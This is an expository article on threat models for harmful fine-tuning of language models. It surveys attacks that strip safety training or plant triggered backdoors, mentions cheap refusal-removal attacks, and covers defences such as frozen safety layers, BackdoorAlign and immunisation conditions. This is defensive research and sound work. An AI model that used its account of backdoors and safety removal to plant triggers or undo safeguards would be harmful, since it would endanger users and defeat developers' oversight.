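# Threat models for fine-tuning language models: stating what attackers and defenders can do

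## Fine-tuning and what a threat model has to state

Fine-tuning means training an existing machine-learning model further. Developers use it to adapt a general language model to one job, such as answering customers or writing code, and to make the model decline dangerous requests. But someone who can retrain the model can also train it to answer those requests. Since 2023, researchers have steadily published such attacks and defences against them. The claim that a defence works has a definite meaning only if researchers specify a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants and can do, and what the defender can do in response.

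### What fine-tuning changes

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Pre-training sets the weights by training the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not consistently answer questions or decline to answer them. Fine-tuning continues training from these weights on far less data, selected for a particular purpose.

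Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. An adapter leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind, the trainer replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only the two thin matrices B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. Training so few numbers lets people with modest hardware fine-tune large models, and the trained part is small enough to share as a separate file. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts both methods as fine-tuning but excludes attacks that work through the prompt alone, since those update no parameters.

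The trainer also chooses between two training signals, either of which can be used with full fine-tuning or an adapter. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies a prompt x with a desired answer y and adjusts the weights to make y more probable, by minimising −log p(y | x). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring function rates them, and training raises the average score. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scoring function is a reward model, a second model trained on people's comparisons between answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates the usual order with OpenAI's InstructGPT: pre-training on raw text, supervised training on ideal answers, training a reward model, then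 reinforcement learning.

Safety training uses these techniques for a narrower purpose. The trainer pairs harmful requests with safe answers, or rewards the model for declining, until it routinely refuses such requests. It is less clear how much else changes in the model, but Li and colleagues collect several findings that suggest the change is shallow. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning often puts a "wrapper" around a capability and leaves the capability itself intact. Other researchers traced refusal to a single direction in the model's internal activations, and others argued that safety training mainly constrains the first few tokens of an answer. These findings don't prove that safety training has to be shallow. But where it is, an attacker only has to remove the model's tendency to refuse, which should take much less data than teaching it something dangerous.

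### Who holds the weights, and what can go wrong

An attacker can change a language model's weights in two ways. If the developer has released the weights, anyone can download the model and retrain it on their own machines, with any data and for as long as they can afford. In a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer uploads data, and the provider runs the training and serves the finished model. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes this service in two stages. The provider first aligns the model (gives it safety training), then fine-tunes it on the customer's data. The customer may be malicious, or may have failed to notice harmful material in a large dataset.

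Vassilev and colleagues group fine-tuning through a public interface and fine-tuning of open weights under one capability, "model control". That is reasonable for a general taxonomy, since the parameters change either way, but it hides the difference that matters most to a defender. A provider can inspect the uploads, choose the training method, test the resulting model, filter its answers and close the account, whereas a developer who has released weights can do none of this to a stranger's copy.

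A threat model also has to state what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals, and grey-box covers the range between. How much an attacker knows about a model is separate from whether they can change it. For example, a customer who fine-tunes a model through a hosted service alters its weights without ever seeing them.

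The damage also comes in two forms, backdoors and alignment drift. A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. Early triggers were odd words; Li and colleagues report later ones that consist of a topic or a long template. Alignment drift is a change in safety behaviour that needs no trigger. The model may begin to answer harmful requests in general, or it may begin to refuse harmless ones. One attack can produce both a backdoor and drift. The distinction matters for testing because a model with a backdoor can pass every test that does not contain the trigger.

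Drift can happen without an attacker, though the evidence is uneven. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, only on a standard dataset of sentences labelled positive or negative, its harmfulness hardly changed. But Li and colleagues found that purely benign examples could compromise the safety of models that had already learned to follow instructions. These results suggest that "benign data" is too coarse a description to predict whether fine-tuning will make a model less safe.

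### Goal, knowledge and capability

NIST's glossary defines *threat modeling* as "a form of risk assessment that models aspects of the attack and defense sides" of an entity, such as a piece of data, an application or a whole system. Machine-learning research has mostly described only the attack side.

The usual scheme for that first side comes from work on spam filters, intrusion detectors and fingerprint readers. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, a paper that first appeared in 2014, proposed to specify an adversary by goal, knowledge and capability. They drew on an older taxonomy, which sorted attacks by whether they tamper with learning or only exploit the finished classifier, by what they violate, and by how narrowly they aim. In the scheme of Biggio and colleagues:

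- The goal is a quantity that the adversary tries to maximise or minimise. A spammer, for instance, maximises the share of spam that the filter lets through.
- Knowledge covers the training data, the features that the classifier looks at, the learning algorithm, the parameters it arrived at, and any feedback the adversary can get by sending queries.
- Capability covers which training or test samples the adversary controls, how many, and how far they can change. The limits include practical ones: a spam message that no longer sells anything is of no use to the spammer.

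They also assumed that the adversary acts rationally. Given all this, a tester can work out the best attack and measure the classifier against it, instead of waiting for real attacks. The scheme's main purpose is to make this derivation possible, which is harder with language models.

Vassilev and colleagues keep the three parts and add two more, the type of AI system and the stage of its life at which the attack takes place. Their taxonomy is the closest thing to an official statement, and the OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) entry lists its March 2025 edition. Older taxonomies recognised three attacker goals: making a system unavailable, making it perform wrongly (an integrity violation), and extracting private information. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse enablement, in which the attacker tries to get round the owner's restrictions on how the system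 is used. This addition was necessary because a model that gives a fluent and correct answer to a dangerous question has not failed in any of the three older senses.

They also list four capabilities against generative systems: control of training data, control of the model, control of documents or web pages that the model reads while in use, and the ability to send queries. Fine-tuning attacks rely mainly on the first two. A stranger who slips bad examples into somebody else's dataset has training data control. Someone who retrains the model to remove its refusals has model control, an attack listed in the taxonomy as "fine-tuning circumvention". The taxonomy doesn't specify how much data or computing power an attacker has, so an attacker with ten examples and an attacker with a computing cluster fall into the same class. It also lacks matching categories for the defender's resources, a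 gap that Li and colleagues try to close with a two-sided model.

### Why the attacker is hard to bound

For about a decade, the standard problem in this field was an attacker who alters an image to fool a classifier. The attacker could change each pixel by at most some small amount, commonly 8 steps on a scale of 255, and won if the classifier then named the wrong object. Researchers knew that real attackers might do something else, but the limit gave them a common standard for comparing results. The attacker was not allowed to retrain the classifier, since retraining could trivially make it inaccurate.

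Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers lost a clear way to measure attacks when they moved to language models. Any text might elicit a harmful answer, so there is no small region around a "correct" input to search. Success is a matter of judgement, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Retraining is now a serious attack, since the attacker wants a particular kind of help from the model and can tolerate some damage to the rest of it. Automated search copes badly with these problems. When the paper was written, people searching over prompts still found worse cases than algorithms did. Rando and colleagues also record the contrary opinion that the new problem may be conceptually simpler, because a defence only has to prevent one behaviour in every context. That may be right about the goal, but it doesn't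 limit what the attacker can do.

In fine-tuning, a budget can partly replace the pixel limit. The budget can cap the number of training examples, steps or attempts, or the computing time. Someone who has downloaded the weights can exceed the budget a researcher chose. Still, stating a budget makes it possible to check the claim that a model is "robust to fine-tuning".

A threat model must also state how clever the attacker can be within the budget. Ordinary machine-learning tests assume that future inputs will resemble past ones, but an attacker who studies the system has every reason to break that assumption. Biggio and colleagues describe the usual result as an arms race in which the designer patches each attack after it happens. They recommend that designers simulate the attacker's next move before deployment and assume as little as possible about what will stay secret. They claim only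 that this slows the arms race by making each new attack take more effort.

Evaluations must therefore test a defence against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and chooses the attack in response. Vassilev and colleagues treat such attacks as part of white-box testing. They explain that these attacks are needed because the common learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in cryptography, so confidence in a defence rests on the attacks that people have tried against it. If those attacks took no account of the defence, their failure is weak evidence that the defence works. Rando and colleagues note that the original evaluations of several language-model defences overestimated their strength.

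An adaptive attacker need not know everything about a defence. Li and colleagues describe BackdoorAlign, in which the provider of a hosted service adds a few safety examples to the customer's data (eleven were enough in the original work), each beginning with a secret string of 150 random tokens. The provider then puts the same string in front of every prompt to trigger the safe behaviour. A fair adaptive test would tell the attacker how the method works but withhold the string, much as a cryptographer publishes the cipher but keeps the key secret. The defence does not protect released weights, because whoever runs the model decides what goes in front of the prompt.

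### The measures

Four quantities recur in this literature. The numbers in the last column are invented.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | inputs that produce the attacker's intended behaviour ÷ all test inputs | 10 harmful answers to 100 harmful requests: 10% |
| Refusal rate | requests that the model declines ÷ all requests of that type | 85 refusals of 100 harmful requests: 85% |
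| Harmfulness score | sum of a judge model's ratings ÷ number of answers | ratings of 1, 1, 2 and 4 on a five-point scale: 2.0 |
| Capability | correct answers ÷ questions in a test of ordinary skill | 70 of 100 mathematics problems solved: 70% |

For a backdoor, the test inputs in the first row are those that contain the trigger. The refusal rate needs to be measured separately on harmful requests, where a high rate is good, and on harmless requests, where a high rate is bad.

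In the table's example, the refusals and successful attacks account for only 95 of the 100 answers. The other five might be evasive or gibberish. Rando and colleagues complain that many automatic judges count every answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker. Such a judge would report a success rate of 15% where a careful reader would find 10%. Huang and colleagues found three names for the same underlying property, "harmful score", "harmfulness score" and "attack success rate", and three ways of measuring it: the share of answers that a moderation model flags, a rating by GPT-4 on a five-point scale, and a search for particular strings of words. A defence that filters its answers with the same model that later grades them will score perfectly, even if harmful answers get past both the filter and the grader.

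Capability belongs beside the other three because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and no use. It matters on the attacker's side as well, since a retrained model that agrees to help and then talks nonsense has not given the attacker much. The measures can also move separately. In further runs on Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues mixed a growing share of harmful examples into the sentence-classification data. The harmful score climbed, while accuracy on the classification task barely changed. A provider who checked only whether the customised model did its job would have seen nothing wrong. (Accuracy on one narrow task is of course weak evidence about what else the model can still do.)

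A bare attack success rate conveys little. Suppose two teams each report a defence with a rate of 10%. The first team tested a hosted service, where the attacker could upload 100 examples and never saw the weights. The second gave the attacker the weights and set no limit on training. The second result would be more impressive if that team had found the best possible attack and both teams had used the same model and judge. But no team can run every attack that unlimited training allows. The second figure covers only the handful of training runs the team tried, and one more run with different data might have given 90%. The first figure may depend heavily on the provider's screening of uploads, which would no longer apply if the weights leaked, and nobody has measured how the second defence would perform inside a service that screens. The two figures therefore give no ground for ranking one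 defence above the other.

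## A two-sided model covering the whole fine-tuning process

Li and colleagues designed their threat model to allow such comparisons. It describes the attacker and defender under parallel headings, covering each party's objectives and level of access, the attacker's knowledge of the target, and the data or models available to the defender. It then places every attack and defence in one of three phases, according to when it intervenes.

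### Before, during and after tuning

The pre-tuning phase lasts until training on the new task begins. Someone chooses a model, may give it safety training, and prepares the data. The attacker is usually a supplier who tampers with the weights before anyone else uses them. The defender tries to make the model resistant to later harmful training, which the survey calls immunisation.

In the during-tuning phase, while the weights are changing, attackers act through the training data or a provider's upload interface. Defenders limit how training can change the weights or reduce the influence of suspicious examples. The post-tuning phase begins when the model or adapter is finished and people start to share, merge or deploy it. An attacker can now publish a malicious adapter, and a defender can scan the finished model or adapter or try to repair it.

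Either a base model or a model that has already had instruction and safety training can enter any of the three phases. The same attack may work on one and fail on the other, so reports of results need to state both the phase and the state of the model.

A single phase label can also mislead. The survey lists BackdoorAlign, the defence with the secret string, under pre-tuning, although the provider also has to act on every later prompt. Attacks can span phases too. In one by Gloaguen and colleagues, the attacker prepares the weights before release, and the victim's own ordinary fine-tuning activates the backdoor. Li and colleagues accept that the phases interact and use them mainly to sort the literature, but a threat model should also list every point at which the defender has to act.

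### The attacker

The model gives the attacker five possible objectives:

- Conditional effect: the backdoor works when its trigger appears.
- Stealth: the model performs as before on ordinary inputs, as far as possible.
- Persistence: the behaviour survives further fine-tuning, merging with other models, a change of adapter or an attempted repair.
- Subversion of safety limits: the attack causes alignment drift.
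- Transfer: the behaviour carries over to other languages, tasks or model families.

Individual studies do not pursue all five objectives at once, and some attackers have no use for most of them. Someone who retrains a downloaded model for private use has nobody to deceive, so they do not need stealth or triggers. They want the fourth objective, and they want the model to stay competent while it complies.

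The attacker may have one of four kinds of access. An attacker with access to training data can add malicious samples to a dataset but cannot change the parameters directly; most of the literature assumes this kind of access. An attacker with access to weights can read and change the parameters directly. An attacker who distributes adapters publishes a backdoored adapter and waits for people to download it, without needing to control anyone's training. The customer of a hosted service can only upload data and observe the resulting model's output. Vassilev and colleagues put the hosted customer and the holder of the weights in one class, while this scheme separates them. But it still groups together two different kinds of people with access to weights: the supplier who tampers with a model and passes it on, and the user who retrains a model and keeps it.

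The attacker's knowledge has three dimensions: the downstream task and its data, the victim's training configuration, and the defence. An attacker can know a lot about one and nothing about the others. The attack by Gloaguen and colleagues needs no knowledge of the victim's data or configuration, but its success rate drops sharply when the victim's task conflicts in meaning with the planted behaviour, so not knowing the task can still make the attack less effective. Knowledge of the defence determines whether the attacker can be adaptive.

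### The defender

The defender's goals change with the phase. Before tuning, the defender wants to harden the model while damaging its existing abilities as little as possible. During tuning, the defender tries to balance the new task against safety as the weights change. After tuning, the goals are detection, which means identifying suspicious models or adapters, and remediation, which means making harmful behaviour less likely or restoring the safety limits without repeating the original training.

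There are four tiers of access. The defences in the last column are examples from the survey.

| Access | What the defender can read | A defence that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Every parameter of the model | BEEAR looks for an internal shift that different triggers have in common, then trains the model to answer safely despite it |
| Adapter | Only the added parameters | PEFTGuard classifies adapters as clean or backdoored from their weights |
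| Output probabilities | The probability of each possible next token | BAIT tries different opening tokens and looks for continuations that are suspiciously certain |
| Text output | Only the finished answer | BEAT joins a harmful test question to a user's input and checks whether the model stops refusing it |

Li and colleagues treat the access a defence requires as a drawback to be compared alongside its results, because methods that need less access are easier to deploy, though usually less able to detect an attack or repair the model. A company that rents a model and receives only text cannot run BEEAR, so BEEAR's success rate is irrelevant to that company. If one defence cuts an attack's success rate to 5% but needs full weights, and another cuts it to 10% but needs only text, the first is better for a party that holds the weights, but anyone else can use only the second.

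Defences that need more access are usually more powerful, but not always. BAIT searches for a fixed target output, so it doesn't apply when a triggered model gives a different harmful answer to each question. BEAT handles that case with less access. The tiers therefore describe who can use a defence but are a poor guide to which backdoors it will catch.

The defender usually doesn't know the trigger or which training samples are poisoned. To make up for this, the defender may hold auxiliary resources, of which the survey lists four kinds:

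- a small set of harmful requests paired with safe answers;
- a small set of ordinary dialogues or task examples, useful for checking that a repair has not damaged the model;
- the base and instruction-trained weights of a model with the same architecture, whose difference shows how safety training moved the parameters;
- a small set of samples already known to be harmful.

A defence may fail or even backfire if the defender's examples show a different kind of harm from the one the attacker wants. RepNoise, which tries to erase harmful information from a model's internal representations, became nearly ineffective after even small changes in the type of harm. Many of the surveyed studies draw the defender's and attacker's examples from the same dataset, which therefore favours the defender.

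### What the model took from two benchmarks

Li and colleagues credit two earlier backdoor-attack benchmarks but don't list what they took from each. Much of what they borrowed is clear from the benchmarks' own threat models.

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports over 200 experiments with eight attacks. It assumes an attacker who can alter training data, change parameters or influence the training process. These abilities closely resemble three of the survey's four kinds of access. Such an attacker might train a backdoored model and publish it on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, where others would download it without knowing about the backdoor. *BackdoorLLM* also rates the practicality of attacks as high for poisoning data, medium for editing weights and low for manipulating a model's hidden activations. The survey treats the need for access as a drawback, and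 these ratings apply much the same idea to the attacker.

Li, Huang and colleagues list training data as the only access that data poisoning requires, but they also describe the poisoner as having full control over the training process. The survey's newer model separates the two more clearly, so an attacker with access only to data does not control training. Someone who slips samples into a stranger's dataset cannot decide how many clean examples surround them or how long training lasts. The benchmark's success rates may therefore overstate how often such an attacker would succeed.

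Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,300 experiments with 12 attacks in *ELBA-Bench*. In the attacks that use fine-tuning, the attacker can change parameters during training, and knows the training algorithm and which parameters it updates. This knowledge corresponds to the survey's second kind. The attacker wants the model to give wrong outputs when the trigger is present and accurate ones otherwise.

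Both benchmarks express this goal as a single quantity for the attacker to minimise:

L_clean + λ · L_trigger

The first term measures the model's error on ordinary inputs, and the second measures how far its answers to triggered inputs are from the attacker's target. The number λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The formula covers stealth and conditional effect but not persistence or transfer, so an attacker can minimise it perfectly and still have a backdoor that disappears after further training.

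The benchmarks' results show why these objectives need separate measurements. In *BackdoorLLM*, one poisoning attack on Mistral 7B Instruct succeeded on about 90% of harmful requests with the trigger and 58% without it. But the original model's rate was already 84%, so the backdoor added very little. The same attack on Llama 2 13B Chat succeeded on 91% with the trigger and 9% without it, so its effect on that model did depend on the trigger.

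Liu and colleagues also measure the false trigger rate, the share of inputs with a false trigger that still produce the attacker's output. One attack on Llama 2 7B Chat, tested on classifying tweets, had a success rate of 100% and left accuracy on clean inputs at 92.5%. Its false trigger rate was 99%, so the backdoor was less precise than the other two figures suggest.

Neither benchmark includes a defender in its threat model, although *BackdoorLLM* tests seven defences. The survey's main addition is the defender's side of the threat model. The survey also covers access through a hosted interface, which the benchmarks' threat models leave out.

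### A broader list of attackers

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, take a wider view. They cover systems in which the model also retrieves documents, keeps memories and operates tools, and they list seven types of attacker. Four mainly matter outside fine-tuning: the ordinary user who writes malicious prompts, the user who refines queries in response to the answers, the person who plants instructions in web pages or emails, and the insider. The other three overlap with the newer model's attackers:

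| Attacker | Access | Relevant defences |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus or data adversary | Can influence data for pre-training, instruction tuning, preferences or evaluation | Records of where data came from, signed datasets, scans for poisoning, private test sets |
| Fine-tuning or adaptation adversary | Can supply adapters, fine-tuning data or model updates | Repeated safety tests, adapter scanning, signed updates, restricted fine-tuning interfaces |
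| Supply-chain adversary | Can tamper with model files, tokenizers, software packages or plug-ins | Signed files, isolated execution, checks on dependencies |

The fine-tuning adversary here combines capabilities that Li and colleagues treat separately. The same row covers someone who publishes an adapter and someone who uploads data to a hosted service, although only the second has to get past a provider's checks. The four kinds of access are better for comparing defences against fine-tuning.

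However, two attacks on the wider list fit none of the four kinds of access. A data adversary can contaminate the tests a defender uses to check a model, and an insider can change which version of the model goes into service. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also stress that their types can overlap, because one person can use initial access to gain more. A threat model should therefore list everything an attacker can reach, even across categories.

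### What the model leaves open

The two-sided model provides a good vocabulary, but researchers could fill in every heading and still disagree about whether a defence had worked. The survey's own summary tables apply the model loosely, with a "capability" column that mixes forms of access, such as white-box editing, with names of techniques, such as pruning. The model itself also lacks four things.

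The survey's threat model doesn't specify the attacker's budget, although the survey cites formal conditions for immunisation that start from a training budget. The hosted attacker might upload ten examples or ten million, once or every day for a year. Some results in the survey depend on such limits. In the reported tests, an attacker had to modify a large share of the training samples to get past BAIT, so BAIT may stop someone who controls a few samples but fail against someone who controls most of them.

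The order of moves is also open. In one experiment, Li and colleagues applied the defences first and then edited the weights. This order fits an attacker who tampers with a hardened model and redistributes it, but not a supplier who poisoned the weights before the defender received them, even though both have access to the weights in the pre-tuning phase. The order also affects what each party can learn. An attacker who moves second can respond to the defence, but in this experiment the choice of layers to edit depended on the model and not on the defence.

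For repair methods, the survey counts a defence as effective if ΔM = M_after − M_before is negative, where M is a risk measure such as the attack success rate. A fall from 90% to 88% therefore passes. A useful threshold for success states the level below which the defender must keep M and, when the attacker wants competent help from the model, how much capability the attacker must preserve for the attack to count.

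Finally, the threat model sets no limit on how much a defence may burden ordinary users. The defender's objectives mention preserving abilities and task performance, but not how much loss is acceptable. Without such a limit, refusing all customisation would count as an excellent defence. Real defences burden users in less obvious ways. When Google restricted some training settings to close an information leak in its fine-tuning service, the service also became less useful to legitimate developers. Defences can also add computation at different stages. The defence called Vaccine adds it once, during safety training, whereas Lisa adds it to every customer's job.

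The template below adds these four fields, marked "added" in the table, to the model that Li and colleagues published. It also widens the survey's phases into a field for control, so that anyone describing a defence like BackdoorAlign has to state everything it depends on.

| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Which of the five objectives the attacker pursues |
| Attacker's access | Training data, weights, adapter distribution or hosted interface, and anything else within reach |
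| Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker knows of the task and data, the training configuration and the defence |
| Attacker's budget (added) | Limits on data, training steps, computing power, money and attempts |
| Defender's goal | What the defender tries to prevent, detect or repair |
| Defender's control | Every phase in which the defender can and must act |
| Defender's access | Full weights, adapter, output probabilities or text |
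| Defender's auxiliary resources | Data and reference models, and how well they match the attack |
| Limit on cost to ordinary users (added) | The largest acceptable loss of capability, rise in refusals of harmless requests, and extra expense or delay |
| Order of moves (added) | Who commits first, and what the other party sees before responding |
| Threshold for success (added) | The attack success rate or harmfulness score that decides the outcome, with any capability that the attacker must preserve |

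Once every field in the threat model is filled in, "the defence works" means that no attack within the stated access, knowledge and budget reaches the threshold, and that ordinary users lose no more than the stated limit. Researchers can rarely prove this claim, but another team can look for a counterexample.

### The template applied to a hosted service

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) are unusual in explicitly stating what both attackers and defenders can do. Their defence relies on the finding that a band of middle layers is largely responsible for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. They found this band by comparing a model's internal vectors for pairs of questions. In the early layers, the vectors for a harmless and a harmful question were about as similar as those for two harmless questions. In deeper layers, the similarity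 within the two kinds of pair began to differ.

To locate the edges of the band more exactly, they scaled the weights of different ranges of layers and counted how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model refused. They called the range with the greatest effect on refusals the "safety layers". In Llama 2 7B Chat, these were layers 6 to 14 of 32, counting from zero. The provider freezes these layers during fine-tuning and trains the rest.

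| Field | Hosted service in *Safety Layers* |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | To obtain a model with weakened safety |
| Attacker's access | Uploads data through the hosted interface; cannot read or change the weights directly, or get past the content filter |
| Attacker's knowledge | Does not know the model's structure, its parameters or the location of the safety layers |
| Attacker's budget (added) | One crafted dataset, with no stated limit on size; the tests used 1,000 to 4,000 examples and three passes through the data |
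| Defender's goal | To keep the model safe whatever data the customer supplies, and to preserve its performance |
| Defender's control | Before tuning, locates the layers and filters uploads; during tuning, freezes the layers; no stated action afterwards |
| Defender's access | Full weights |
| Defender's auxiliary resources | Harmful and harmless questions, including the 721 that sound dangerous, and a moderation model |
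| Limit on cost to ordinary users (added) | None stated; the main tests report task performance and general knowledge |
| Order of moves (added) | The provider settles the defence, the customer uploads data without knowing which layers are frozen, and the provider trains the model |
| Threshold for success (added) | None stated; the tests report the share of 520 harmful requests that the model is willing to answer, and a harmfulness score from 1 to 5 |

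Freezing the safety layers seems to work well when the fine-tuning data contains nothing openly harmful. Full fine-tuning on ordinary data raised the share of harmful requests that four models were willing to answer by an average of 25.5 percentage points. With the safety layers frozen, the share rose by 3.5 points. On harmless data written to encourage compliance, it rose by 58.0 points with full fine-tuning and 2.8 points with the layers frozen.

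Li, Yao and colleagues also mixed openly harmful examples into 1,000 ordinary ones. On Llama 2 Chat, the models were willing to answer these shares of the harmful requests:

| Harmful examples added | Full fine-tuning | Safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.0% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 53.7% | 25.6% |
| 200 | 93.5% | 68.3% |

The threat model assumes that the filter blocks explicitly malicious uploads, while these tests represent a service whose filter has missed every harmful example. That is a reasonable stress test, but the right row for a real service depends on how much its filter misses, which the tests don't measure. If a customer uploaded 200 harmful examples and the filter removed three-quarters of them, 50 would remain, and the first row would be a better guide than the last.

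The assumption about knowledge is also weak. All four models have public weights, and the paper identifies the safety layers in each. A customer of a service that hosts one of these models could look up the layers or repeat the analysis. The customer still couldn't unfreeze them, but might be able to design data that attacks the model through the other layers. The main experiments don't test this attack.

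The threat model also doesn't state how much task performance the defender is willing to lose. On ordinary data, freezing the layers lowered Llama 2 7B Chat's task score, which measures overlap with reference answers, from 0.270 to 0.248, or about 8%. A provider willing to lose 10% would accept this, but one with a 5% limit would not. In many of the other comparisons, the frozen version did as well or better. The main tests also don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests after fine-tuning, although the 721 questions used to find the layers could have measured this.

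Li, Yao and colleagues also propose the method for people who download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on their own machines. These users do not want to weaken the model's safety, and freezing the layers protects them from doing so by accident. This scenario includes no attacker, since a hostile user with the same weights would leave the layers unfrozen.

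## An attacker with released weights and a limited training budget

A developer can't control copies of a model after releasing its weights, but can try beforehand to increase the resources needed for harmful retraining. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed preparing a model so that adapting it to a harmful task would take at least as much training as starting from random weights. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into formal conditions for successfully defending a language model, defined in terms of the attacker's training budget. Their threat model covers most of the template.

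| Field | Released weights, limited budget |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | To get help with harmful or illegal tasks that safety training would block; needs no stealth and no trigger |
| Attacker's access | Full weights; can change the architecture, the training method and the way the model runs |
| Attacker's knowledge | Has enough harmful data for the task; tests should include attackers who know the defence |
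| Attacker's budget (added) | A limited number of training steps, too few to train a language model from scratch |
| Defender's goal | To keep harmfulness below a threshold, at any number of steps or for as many as the attacker can afford |
| Defender's control | Before tuning only, up to the release |
| Defender's access | Full weights |
| Defender's auxiliary resources | Examples of harm, but not the attacker's own |
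| Limit on cost to ordinary users (added) | Similar performance on harmless tasks and, ideally, similar ease of harmless fine-tuning; "similar" has no fixed value |
| Order of moves (added) | The defender commits and releases the model; the attacker can study it before training |
| Threshold for success (added) | A harmfulness level φ chosen by the defender; no stated capability that the attacker must preserve |

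People already retrain released models in this way. In February 2024, Rosati and colleagues searched Hugging Face for "uncensored" language models and got 267 results. Many such models are for fiction or role-play, and the researchers found none explicitly trained for fraud or other crimes.

### Harmful training

Rosati and colleagues define the attack as an optimisation problem. With the budget written into the formula, it is:

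θ_best = argmin over θ_t, with t ≤ T, of E[ L(M(X; θ_t), Y) ]

- M is the model, and θ_t are its parameters after t training steps. A step is one update of the weights, computed from a small batch of examples. The released model has parameters θ_0.
- X is a prompt and Y the harmful answer that the attacker wants. The attacker draws these pairs from a dataset called D_harmful.
- L is the loss, usually the −log p(Y | X) that supervised fine-tuning minimises.
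- E is the average over the dataset, and argmin selects the parameters for which that average is lowest.
- T is the largest number of steps the attacker can afford.

The attacker trains on harmful answers until the budget runs out and keeps the best version found along the way. Rosati and colleagues' definition covers only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning or direct editing of the weights. They let the attacker change the model's architecture, but the formula counts only training steps, so it does not measure the resources such a change uses or saves.

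### The four conditions

A defender who changes the original model M before release produces an immunised model, M′. M_t and M′_t are the two models after t steps of further training. The function f measures harmfulness, with higher values worse, and g measures ordinary capability.

| Condition | Formal statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Strong resistance | f(M′_t) ≤ φ for every t | Harmful training never takes the model past the threshold |
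| Weak resistance | f(M′_t) ≤ φ for every t ≤ T | Harmful training does not take it past the threshold within the attacker's budget |
| Stability | g(M′_0) ≈ g(M_0) on a reference dataset | Before any further training, the immunised model is about as capable as the original |
| Generalisation | A defence built with D_harm resists training on D′_harm, which shares no examples with it | The defence works against harmful data that the defender has not seen |
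| Trainability | The best g of M′ after t₁ steps ≈ the best g of M after t₂ steps on a harmless dataset, with t₁ and t₂ at most ε apart | Harmless fine-tuning works about as well and takes about as long |

The two versions of the paper print the inequality for weak resistance in opposite directions. The table follows the wording of the first version, in which Rosati and colleagues require that training a harmful model exceed the attacker's budget. That version also defined strong resistance as a limit as t goes to infinity. The later requirement that the condition hold at every t is safer, because an attacker can stop at any step. A model that becomes harmful at step 300 and harmless again by step 1,000 has still failed.

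Resistance and generalisation constrain the attacker. Generalisation can be in-domain or cross-domain. For example, a defence built with some toxic text generalises in-domain if it also works against other toxic text, and cross-domain if it works against answers to questions about crime. Cross-domain generalisation is much harder, and Rosati and colleagues leave open how much of it to expect.

Stability and trainability protect ordinary users. Trainability is optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune still resists harmful fine-tuning. But if a defence also blocks harmless fine-tuning, people who want to do that would have a motive to undo the defence, and Rosati and colleagues expect strong social pressure to undo it.

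The stability condition applies only at step 0. None of the four conditions requires the model to keep working during harmful training, so a model that starts producing gibberish under attack can satisfy them all.

### Setting the threshold for harm

Rosati and colleagues recommend setting the threshold φ at the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. They also describe a weaker option: the defended model only has to be less harmful than an undefended model after a successful attack. They don't regard this as a real defence, though it may give researchers a first target on difficult datasets. A negligible improvement would meet this weaker standard, as it would the survey's test that risk must fall after a repair.

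Their own demonstration shows how much the result depends on the harmfulness measure. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat harmful questions from a public dataset, and GPT-4 rated the answers 1.22 on average on a five-point scale. They used this score as the threshold φ. They then immunised the model by training it to make refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely, and attacked it by fine-tuning it on 300 harmful question-and-answer pairs, in 75 steps of four pairs each. The attacked model again scored 1.22 on 80 other questions, which meets the threshold.

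But sample answers from step 50 onwards were strings of disconnected words, which the judge presumably rated as harmless. The immunised model could still predict ordinary text before the attack, but it couldn't learn a harmless new task. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the experiment shows neither strong nor weak resistance. The run was too short, and a higher learning rate (the size of each update) produced a harmful model.

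They also concede that the GPT-4 rating had little validation as a measure of harm. The approach needs agreement about what counts as harmful, and any definition may give more weight to harms against some groups than against others. It also needs collections of harmful examples, which could help attackers if they leaked. Henderson and colleagues face the same problem of defining harm, because their method requires choosing in advance which tasks to block, and they leave that value judgement to the developer.

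### What the attacker pays

Suppose a defence raises the number of steps needed to pass φ from 100 to 10,000, and each step costs one cent. This raises the cost of the attack from $1 to $100. An attacker with $50 can afford only 5,000 steps and fails, while one with $500 succeeds. The defence has weak resistance against the first attacker and none against the second. Rosati and colleagues cite real attacks that brought refusal rates in Llama 2 models close to zero for less than $200.

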